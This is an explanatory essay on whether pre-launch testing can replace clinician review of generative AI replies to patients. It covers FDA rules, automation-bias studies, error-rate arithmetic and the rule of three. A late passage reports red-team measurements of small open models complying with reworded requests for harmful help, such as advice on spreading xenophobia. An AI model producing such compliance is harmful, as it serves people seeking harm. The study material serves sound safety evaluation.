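# When testing before launch can replace human review of each output of a generative AI system

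## Checking outputs, testing systems, and the risk that remains

Output review and pre-deployment testing are two ways to keep a generative AI system's mistakes from hurting people. In output review, a qualified person checks an individual output before anyone acts on it. Pre-deployment testing covers all the evidence people gather about a system's behaviour before putting it to real use, which regulators call "premarket" evidence. An organisation that trusts its tests enough may move to unreviewed release, in which outputs reach the user or take effect without a person checking them first. Whether testing can justify this is a pressing question in medicine, where regulators have to decide what software may tell a patient without a clinician's involvement.

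For example, a patient might write to a clinic that they have felt dizzy since starting a new blood-pressure tablet, and ask whether to halve the dose. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, drafts a reply. Under output review, a doctor checks the draft against the patient's record and corrects it if necessary before sending it, whereas under unreviewed release the patient receives the draft within seconds.

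### What makes a system generative

*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes generative AI as models that mimic the structure of existing data to make new content, such as text, images or audio. Earlier medical AI mostly did narrower work, such as outlining an organ on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of a disease, so a tester could say in advance what kind of input the system would get and what kinds of answer it could give.

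Nobody can say that of the clinic's drafting system. Its inputs are open-ended because patients can type anything, including combinations of symptoms, drugs and test results that never came up during development. Its outputs vary as widely and can go beyond its intended task. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb interacts with a drug. An ordinary version returns what the literature reports. A generative version might make up an interaction, which engineers call a hallucination. It might also recommend a different herb and drug, which would be directing treatment rather than providing reference information.

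The same question can also get different answers. A language model writes a reply one word or fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the pick departs from the most likely candidate. Two patients who send identical messages may therefore get different advice, and rephrasing a question may also change the advice. One good reply in testing doesn't show that the next reply to the same question will be good. The FDA concluded that it is "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" such a model might receive.

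### Judging a case and judging a system

The doctor who reads the draft to the dizzy patient can see that this patient has kidney disease and can stop the reply, but learns little about how the system will handle the next thousand messages. To find that out, testers might run 2,000 old messages through the system, have clinicians grade the replies, and find a dangerous error in 20 of them. The clinic then knows roughly how often the system makes dangerous errors, but not which of tomorrow's replies will contain one.

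Suppose that a share *p* of drafts contain a serious error, and that reviewers notice and correct a share *s* of those drafts, called the reviewer sensitivity. Out of *N* drafts, *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) wrong replies reach patients with review, and *N* × *p* without it. With invented figures of 10,000 drafts a month, *p* = 1% and *s* = 70%, 30 wrong replies reach patients with review and 100 without it. To do no worse without a doctor's review, the maker would have to reduce *p* to 0.3%. Testing helps only indirectly, by showing the maker what to repair and giving the clinic an estimate of the remaining *p*.

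Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers *s*, and the smaller *s* is, the less the clinic loses by dropping the doctor's review. The calculation is crude because it treats all serious errors as equally serious and ignores both the good drafts that a hurried doctor makes worse and the patients harmed while they wait.

US quality regulations that took effect in 1997 required medical device makers to validate any process whose results later inspection and test could not fully verify (the consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX reproduces the clause). Sterilisation is the standard example, because checking a sealed packet means opening it, which spoils it. The FDA told its inspectors to find out whether later checks could fully verify a process's results before inspecting that process for validation. Since February 2026 the US regulation has instead incorporated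 ISO 13485, an international quality standard with a nearly identical requirement. Regulators have therefore long accepted testing a process when nobody can fully check its products. However, a steriliser repeats one cycle on much the same load, while the messages the clinic's system receives always vary.

### Validation, residual risk and change

Validation means showing that the finished system does what its users need in its intended setting. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA distinguishes it from verification, which provides objective evidence that the work of one development stage meets that stage's requirements. At the clinic, engineers verify that the software pulls the right drug list from the patient's record. They validate the system by showing that its replies are correct and usable for the people who actually write in. A product can pass every verification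 and still fail validation if its requirements were wrong from the start. Machine-learning engineers sometimes use "validation" for a tuning step during training, but the FDA says in its glossary of digital-health terms that it typically avoids this usage.

The FDA's staff wrote in 2002 that "A developer cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. They treated validation as building a level of confidence, with more work for more hazardous functions. In most cases, they wrote, testing alone could not establish that software was fit for use, so developers also had to inspect code, review designs and tightly control the development process. They had much simpler software in mind, and much of this extra work is hard to do for a generative product. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, often in a foundation model, a general-purpose model that the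 product's maker builds on and that another company may have trained without disclosing how.

Some risk therefore remains, whatever the maker does. The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after the maker has put its risk controls in place. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A doctor's review of every draft is one such control, so removing it raises the residual risk unless another control makes up the difference.

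ISO 14971 requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't fix an acceptable level, so each maker must decide whether, for example, one dangerous reply in 10,000 is tolerable. According to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, if the overall risk fails the maker's criteria, the maker can add controls, change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of that works, it must abandon development. A maker that goes ahead must tell users about any significant risk that remains.

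All this evidence applies only to the version that was tested. The FDA's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it gets the same input, and it does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined process in which it learns, for instance from new cases, and an update then puts the new version into service. The FDA treated the two as ends of a spectrum.

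Generative systems fit the definition of a locked system awkwardly, because a language model's output is partly random and it can answer the same question in two ways while its parameters stay fixed. When deciding whether to trust a test, it is more useful to call a system locked if it stays as it was when tested and adaptive if it changes after launch. A product can also change without any action by its maker if the company behind its foundation model updates that model.

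The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, about four in five, a change made after the first release introduced the defect. The agency advised developers to re-establish validation after any change, even a small one, because a local edit can break distant parts of a program.

### How medical software reaches the US market

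The FDA regulates devices, a category that includes software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records, along with some decision-support tools that let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. Devices fall into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III), and most Class I devices need no premarket review. For the rest there are three main routes:

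- **510(k) notification** is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, meaning as safe and effective.
- **A De Novo request** is for a device of low to moderate risk with no such predecessor. The maker has to show that suitable controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.
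- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. It is the most stringent route, and the maker must supply clinical evidence.

Under this scheme the FDA judges a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The service puts the number of authorised AI-enabled devices at about 1,450, most of them cleared through 510(k), and as of June 2026 it could find no generative device among them. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative device. Either way, there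 is very little precedent, and 510(k) may be an awkward route for later products, because the FDA expects that comparing a generative device with a non-generative predecessor would probably reveal technical differences that raise different questions of safety.

### When nobody can check the output

A doctor with fifty messages a day can read every draft. In other settings this is impractical or impossible, most obviously because of volume. At two minutes a draft, a service that answers a million messages a day would need more than 4,000 people reading for eight hours each. This obstacle is partly financial, and escalation, in which the system passes uncertain, risky or out-of-scope cases to a person, can reduce the number of drafts people have to read.

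Spending more money is less likely to make review fast enough. If a patient is talking to the system by telephone, a reviewer who takes a minute to check each sentence makes the conversation unworkable. Software that adjusts a treatment from moment to moment leaves even less time for review.

Often no expert is present to check the output. A patient using an app at home is the only person who sees the answer, and is using the app because they do not already know it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), reporting on a discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026, notes that limited expertise can make it harder for users to recognise errors.

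Sometimes even an available expert cannot judge the output. If the system condenses 3,000 pages of records into one, a doctor would have to read all 3,000 to confirm that nothing important is missing. If it estimates a risk from patterns in an image that no radiologist can see, the radiologist has nothing to compare the estimate with. Having a doctor sign off on such outputs does not add a check.

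### An argument for unreviewed release

These obstacles are where the case for relying on tests begins. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. **Review is impossible or adds little.** Nobody can check the outputs in time or competently, or the people who do check them catch few of the errors.
2. **Tests bound the failure rate low enough for the harm at stake.** The maker can give an upper limit for how often the system fails, and that limit is acceptable given how bad a failure would be. A wrong dose demands a far lower limit than a wrong appointment time.
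3. **Test results carry over to real use.** A failure rate measured on last year's messages, say, also holds for the patients who write in now.
4. **The system stays as tested, or its changes are tested too.** This covers the maker's own updates and those that arrive through the foundation model.
5. **Failures that slip through are found and stopped before much harm is done.** Somebody watches the system in use and has both the means and the authority to intervene.

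If all five hold, the argument runs, outputs may go out with no person checking them first.

Even if the clinic can't review each output, that alone doesn't justify using the system without review, because the clinic could also choose not to use it for that task. The premises about testing, real use and change must all be true, because a failure rate helps the clinic only if it applies to the clinic's own patients and the version now running. Monitoring addresses the errors that remain, but it helps more with harms that build up slowly than with a single dangerous reply, such as one that tells someone having a heart attack to go back to bed.

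The argument also leaves open what "low enough" should mean. The clinic where a doctor now reads every draft could reasonably insist that unreviewed replies do no more harm than reviewed ones, which meant 0.3% in the invented figures above. But the patient alone at night may otherwise have to guess or wait until morning for an answer, so a system with a higher failure rate could still leave them better off.

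## How many errors human review catches

The comparison of 30 wrong replies with a doctor's review to 100 without it left out the drafts that the doctor makes worse. A hurried doctor might change a correct dose to a wrong one, or delete a warning that the patient needed. These added errors matter little while the system is poor. As the system improves, the doctor has fewer errors to fix and more correct drafts to damage, and at some point review adds more errors than it removes.

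### The break-even point

Let *e* be the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong (*p* in the earlier example). Let *s* be the reviewer sensitivity, as before, and let *q* be the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. With review, patients receive the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, a share *e*(1 − *s*) of the total, and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, a share (1 − *e*)*q*. So:

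residual error with review = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*q*

Without review, the residual error is simply *e*. Review lowers the error rate if *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*q* < *e*. Multiplying out and cancelling *e* from both sides leaves *q* < *e*(*s* + *q*), so review helps only when

*e* > *q* / (*s* + *q*)

At the break-even point, reviewers fix exactly as many outputs as they spoil.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch half of all errors (*s* = 0.5) and spoil one correct output in 500 (*q* = 0.2%). The break-even point, above which review reduces errors, is then 0.002/0.502, or about 0.4%. If the system errs in 2% of its outputs, review cuts the error rate to about 1.2%, but if it errs in 0.3%, review raises the rate to about 0.35%.

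A maker who wants to end review of the 2% system could aim for an error rate of 1.2% or one below 0.4%. At 1.2%, a new version used without review would expose patients to no more errors than they face now. But doctors who reviewed that version would lower its rate to about 0.8%, so the clinic would lose that improvement by ending review. Review adds nothing only when the system's own error rate is below 0.4%.

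Review can make patients safer even when it adds more errors than it removes, because some errors are more harmful than others. Out of 100,000 outputs from the system with the 0.3% error rate, reviewers fix 150 and introduce errors into about 199, so patients receive about 49 more errors than they would without review. If the 150 include overdoses and most of the 199 are muddled sentences, patients are still safer with review. Review reduces total harm here whenever the errors it removes are on average more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the ones it adds.

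Raw error counts don't reflect large differences in harm. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method of evaluating radiology reports, four radiologists logged 1,582 errors in reports that mostly contained deliberately inserted mistakes, and judged only 29% of the errors clinically significant. They logged more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 against 741) but fewer clinically significant ones (198 against 262).

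### What reviewers catch

In the experiment closest to the clinic's situation, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which collects published figures on human detection, reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as badly with false statements as with omissions. If *s* is 0.3 and *q* stays at the illustrative 0.2%, the break-even point rises to about 0.7%, and review lowers the 2% system's error rate only to 1.6%.

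People can do much better when finding errors is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review article, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with inserted errors such as omissions, misspellings and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. A reader can spot many of these errors from the report alone. But the doctor checking a fluent reply to the dizzy patient has to remember or look up the patient's kidney function to find the wrong advice, with forty-nine other messages waiting.

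Reviewers have trouble catching omissions even with the source open. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians read a medical document beside an AI-written summary and highlighted the important sentences that the summary had left out. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, and regard this as an optimistic upper bound for ordinary work. In another study they cite, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports, and individually caught between 42% and 92% of them. So even if a clinic knows its average *s*, some of its reviewers may miss more than half of the errors.

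A comparison from practice also suggests a low *s*. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up consultations, cites a vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If every automated finding were genuine, the clinicians would have caught the problem in at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. That assumption is doubtful, because in a separate study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten outside clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether such automated flags were real errors.

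Clinicians also filter drafts by refusing to use them, which experiments on editing don't measure. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error-finder on real drafts and reports a fall from 0.69 errors per draft to 0.27 among the drafts that clinicians chose to use. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning, including failures to send a patient for urgent care and missing advice about when to seek help, made up a larger share of the errors that remained. These are among the errors most likely to hurt someone, so removing 60% of errors may remove much less than 60% of the harm.

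### Automation bias in experiments

Reviewers miss errors partly because the machine's answer changes their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect, before language models were common in clinics. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

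When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These radiologists could read the images well enough, but the suggestion led many to give up a correct reading. Experience helped, though *s* was below one half even for the very experienced group.

Later trials with language models found the same tendency in doctors who had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three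 of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The scores are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Consulting the AI was also optional, as it would not be for a doctor whose job is to approve AI drafts. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, which further reduces the measured effect.

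It is rarely possible to work out both *s* and *q* from a single experiment, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to do so. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but remained below the 87.5% accuracy of CORA's own answers in the same decisions.

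CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians still ended up with the right answer in 31 of these, so *s* was about 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians ended up wrong in 67 of these, so *q* was about 10%. Without review, the error rate would have been 12.5%, but the physicians' final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time. With these values of *s* and *q*, review would reduce errors only for a system that was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

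That *q* is probably far too high for the clinic. In 61 of the 67 cases, the physicians started with a wrong answer of their own and ended with a wrong answer. Someone who edits a finished draft has no answer of their own to defend and will usually leave a correct draft alone. The experiment also used exam-style questions and one of the weaker models available. It is better evidence about *s*, because in all 31 successes the physicians had reached the right answer before they saw CORA's wrong one. They never corrected CORA when their own first answer was also wrong, and a reviewer who starts from the draft has no first answer to check it against.

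Citations can help reviewers reject a wrong answer, but they can also lead reviewers to accept one. When physicians who had the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA, they abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 where they saw no supporting citation. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which citations looked convincing, but a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), found a similar problem with explanations. Systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

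Some evidence from real consultations, however, suggests that doctors do not simply adopt a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which a classifier did barely better than chance at telling the notes of assisted doctors from those of unassisted ones. Copying the chatbot should have made the assisted doctors' notes look different. The result may not apply to doctors who approve written replies, because they have only the message and the record, whereas the doctors in the trial could question and examine the patient.

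### Rarer errors and shorter reading times

The value of *s* probably falls as the system improves, so a clinic probably can't measure it once and use the formula from then on. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and then fail to catch the few errors that do occur. A doctor who reads fifty drafts a day sees about one error a day at an error rate of 2%, but only about one every 20 working days at 0.1%.

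The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to see, since a maker will tend to repair the obvious ones first. Both effects raise the break-even point while *e* is falling towards it. Suppose the system's error rate drops to 0.5%. With *s* still at 0.5, review would reduce that slightly, to 0.45%. If *s* has meanwhile dropped to 0.2, review raises it to about 0.6%. (These figures are again invented.)

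The experiments can't show how steep the decline is, because they contain so many errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the trial in Pakistan altered half of them. People who keep finding errors have reason to stay alert, so the measured values of *s* may well overstate how well reviewers catch a good system's errors. But a doctor who knows the patient may notice things that a participant reading an invented case cannot.

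AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation more when they are busy, and that clinics often introduce AI to save the time that careful checking would take. Checking every claim in a draft reply against the patient's record may take a doctor as long as writing the reply, so to save time the doctor has to skip some checks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to the machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This suggests that long summaries and complex cases, where errors are hardest to spot, also get the least effective review.

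The direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts judged from tissue images whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The researchers did no formal test because there were only 38 such cases. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that experts resisted 93% of the wrong advice.

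A clinic could try to raise *s* by giving the doctor a second model that checks the first. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a model to compare a consultation note with the transcript. On a measure where guessing would score 0.5, these checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a note with added or altered content from its clean version, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flaw was an omission. A better method listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Two versions of it caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the clean ones.

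The doctors in Biro's simulation caught roughly the same share of errors on their own. If a doctor and a checker each caught 30% of errors independently, together they would catch 51%. But they may well miss the same errors, and a doctor who comes to trust the checker may search less. The checkers are also worst at catching omissions, which make up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written notes, according to published audits.

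### When the system is better than the reviewer

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors who correct AI will soon make some kinds of care worse. They relied on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people with AI improved results where people alone did better than AI alone, but worsened them where AI alone did better. Emanuel and his co-authors blame deskilling, the loss of abilities that doctors no longer practise, and algorithm aversion, a tendency to overrule a machine even after learning that it is more accurate.

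Algorithm aversion raises *q* because reviewers overrule correct outputs, while automation bias lowers *s* because they accept wrong ones. The same doctor can approve a plausible but wrong dose on a busy morning and overrule a correct but surprising one that afternoon.

A system that beats the doctor on average may still benefit from the doctor's review. A doctor who would get 10% of replies wrong alone can improve a system that gets 2% wrong, provided the doctor's changes fix more replies than they spoil. A doctor who steps in only when the patient's record shows an allergy to the recommended drug will easily meet that condition, but one who rewrites whatever looks unfamiliar may not. A clinic can reduce *q* by limiting what reviewers change, although it will also lose some good corrections.

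In the best recent trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US physicians on written cases. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted a specially instructed version of GPT-4, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either combination. The AI clearly improved the physicians' scores, but the trial doesn't show that adding physicians made the results better or worse than the AI's alone.

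In one trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than physicians who answered first, even though answering first is an obvious defence against automation bias. This is expected when the AI's advice is mostly good, because deferring to it is then usually right. The trial included no deliberate errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

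The JAMA essay acknowledges that most of the evidence on both sides comes from simulated cases. Two of its authors also have financial interests in medical AI. In a reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure. Even a trustworthy value for *e* may therefore not measure harm to patients, whether or not a person reviews the outputs.

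### What review does besides catching errors

Defenders of human review value it for more than catching errors. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because medicine is care for people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). A doctor who silently approves drafts provides little human contact, but review also has practical functions.

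Reviewers can catch errors that nobody foresaw. Graders in a test usually look for the failures on their list, while a doctor may notice that the dizzy patient's message was written by a worried daughter asking about someone else. Reviewers also fit general advice to local circumstances. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery and found that much of their editing of AI drafts adapted a generic answer to local practice and to what patients expected. A maker can give the system a hospital's rules and test again, but only for the circumstances it knows about. Testing, however, can reveal some unforeseen errors that are invisible in a single case. If the system gives older women slightly weaker advice, no doctor will see the difference in one draft, but a test may reveal it across 2,000 drafts.

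Reviewers' corrections also show a system's maker where to look for faults. For example, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that doctors often correct names, drug doses and details of tests in AI-written notes. Testing before launch provides similar information, but only until launch. Reviewing a sample of outputs after launch could continue to provide some of it without a person reading every output.

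These data are easy to misread, however. With the illustrative figures from before (*e* = 2%, *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2%), doctors would change about 1.2% of drafts in ways that matter, and a sixth of those changes would be mistakes. A clinic that took the rate of changes for the error rate would therefore put it at 1.2% instead of 2%. If the rate of changes then fell, the system might have improved or the doctors might have stopped reading closely. High agreement between doctors and a system, such as the rates reported from Utah's automated prescription renewals, could likewise reflect an accurate system or inattentive doctors. To find out which, a clinic can slip known errors into the drafts and count how many its doctors catch, or have other clinicians judge a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers.

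Human review also establishes who is responsible. When a doctor approves a reply, the patient, the clinic and a court know whose decision it was. The clinical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability are still based on human supervision, and that insurers and other payers have no category for care without a clinician. A failure rate from testing doesn't determine who must answer for a failure. A law or contract could make the system's maker or the clinic answerable, and good test results would help them judge the risk they were accepting. That might be fairer than the present arrangement, in which a doctor who catches a third of the errors can be blamed for the rest.

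## What a clean test record proves about rare failures

Before the clinic lets replies go out unreviewed, it needs to know how often the system could make dangerous errors. Suppose the maker reports that testers found no dangerous errors in thousands of cases. That record puts an upper limit on the error rate, which is simple to calculate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. A system that fails once in 50,000 cases will usually pass a test of a few thousand.

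### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system makes a dangerous error. Assume for now that testers draw each case independently from the kind of messages the system will meet in use. One case comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* cases in a row come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

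(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The resulting "rule of three" is that after *n* clean cases, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

If all 2,000 old messages in the clinic's test had produced safe replies, the clinic could rule out an error rate above 0.15%. In the earlier invented example, unreviewed replies needed an error rate no higher than 0.3%, which about 1,000 clean cases would be enough to show. The numbers that matter in Utah's automated prescription renewals are 250 and 1,000 clean cases, for which the rule gives limits of 1.2% and 0.3%. To rule out a rate above one dangerous error in 10,000, the clinic needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take clinicians 1,000 hours to grade at two minutes each.

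The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system is safe enough. If a maker tests twenty versions that are all slightly too dangerous, about one of them will pass by luck, and a clinic that hears only about that one will be misled. A stricter standard of 99% confidence raises the ceiling from 3/*n* to about 4.6/*n*, so the clinic would need 46,000 clean cases instead of 30,000 to show the same ceiling.

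Good systems often fail this test too. A system that errs on average once in 30,000 cases has a third of the allowed error rate, but only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to err at most about once in 285,000 cases.

### Tests that find a few failures

A single error need not sink the system, but it makes the test more expensive. The usual tool here is the Clopper–Pearson interval. To get its upper end, testers who have found *k* failures look for the highest *p* at which they would still see *k* or fewer failures 5% of the time. With *k* = 0 this is the calculation above. For small failure rates the results are roughly as follows:

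| Dangerous errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed to rule out more than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170,000 |

In the earlier example, graders found 20 dangerous errors in 2,000 replies. The best estimate of the dangerous error rate is 1%, and the upper limit is about 1.45%. Testers who also want a lower limit usually allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives a range from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

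These figures hold only if the testers choose the number of cases before testing starts. Testers who keep adding cases after each failure, and stop as soon as the results look acceptable, will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

Repairing the error may introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the only way to become confident that a repair has done no damage is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. A cautious clinic would therefore start counting again from zero after a repair, although makers will want to continue the old count.

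### Graders who miss failures

The rule of three assumes that graders notice every dangerous error. If they notice only a share *g*, the chance that a test case produces a dangerous error and they catch it is *g* × *p*, so a clean record only shows that *p* is below about 3/(*g* × *n*). If graders miss half the dangerous errors, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Then 30,000 clean cases rule out only rates above one in 5,000, and the clinic needs 60,000 to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

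If graders did no better than the doctors in Biro's simulation, *g* would be about 30%, the ceiling would be 10/*n*, and the clinic would need 100,000 clean cases. Graders whose only job is to find errors should do better.

Testers can measure *g* by planting errors, as they can for reviewers, but only for the kinds of error they think to plant. If graders never notice when a reply leaves out needed advice on when to seek urgent help, *g* is zero for that kind of error, and clean cases put no upper limit on how often it occurs, however many there are.

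Automated graders make large tests practical, but they also make errors. If one wrongly flagged 3% of good replies, as the more cautious of Fox's checkers did with notes, clinicians would have to review about 900 false alarms in a test of 30,000. Revisiting their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, and that doubts about the "test oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is right, had become more important. The clinic would likewise find it easier to generate 30,000 replies than to judge them.

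### From a rate to a number of patients

How many dangerous replies a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces depends on the volume. The clinic sends 10,000 replies a month, or 120,000 a year, so about 12 a year would be dangerous. If one in ten of those injures somebody, and the rest do no harm because the patient ignores the advice or a pharmacist steps in, that makes about one injury a year. At the same rate, a service that answers a million messages a day would send 36,500 dangerous replies a year.

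Twelve failures a year is the highest average consistent with 30,000 clean cases, and the true number may be far lower, even zero. To show that a system will average less than one failure over *V* uses, testers need about 3*V* clean cases. For one year at the clinic, that is 360,000 cases, or three years' worth of messages.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how likely a system that has run without failure is to keep doing so. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that the system will run equally long again without failure is only 50%. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of *t* more is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Counting messages instead of hours, if the clinic's system handles 30,000 test cases without a dangerous reply, it has a 20% chance of getting through its first year of 120,000 replies without one.

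### Near-duplicates, repeated samples and clusters

The rule of three applies only to independent test cases, and a language model can easily produce thousands that aren't independent. Suppose the maker takes 1,000 real messages and has a model reword each one thirty ways. If the system treats all thirty versions of a message alike, the maker has effectively tested 1,000 cases, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%.

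Rewordings are usually only partly alike. As a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 30,000 cases to the equivalent of about 7,700, which raises the ceiling to about one in 2,600.

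However, rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 requests for harmful help, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how often small open models would comply. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A clean result for one wording is thus weak evidence about another, so rewordings are worth testing, though they still cover only the 1,000 situations that the maker started with.

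Testers can also run the same message many times, because the replies are partly random. Thirty thousand clean replies to the dizzy patient's message would put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the error rate for that message, but the rate for other messages would remain almost unknown. To put the same limit on the average rate across messages, the clinic needs replies to 30,000 different messages. One reply to each is enough, but it doesn't show how many of those messages could get a wrong reply if they were sent again.

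Angell and colleagues gave 313 requests for harmful help to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word and they took one reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they turned on the usual random sampling and took 10,000 replies to each request, 74% got at least one harmful reply. A maker who tests with random sampling off and launches with it on has therefore tested a different system from the one it launches.

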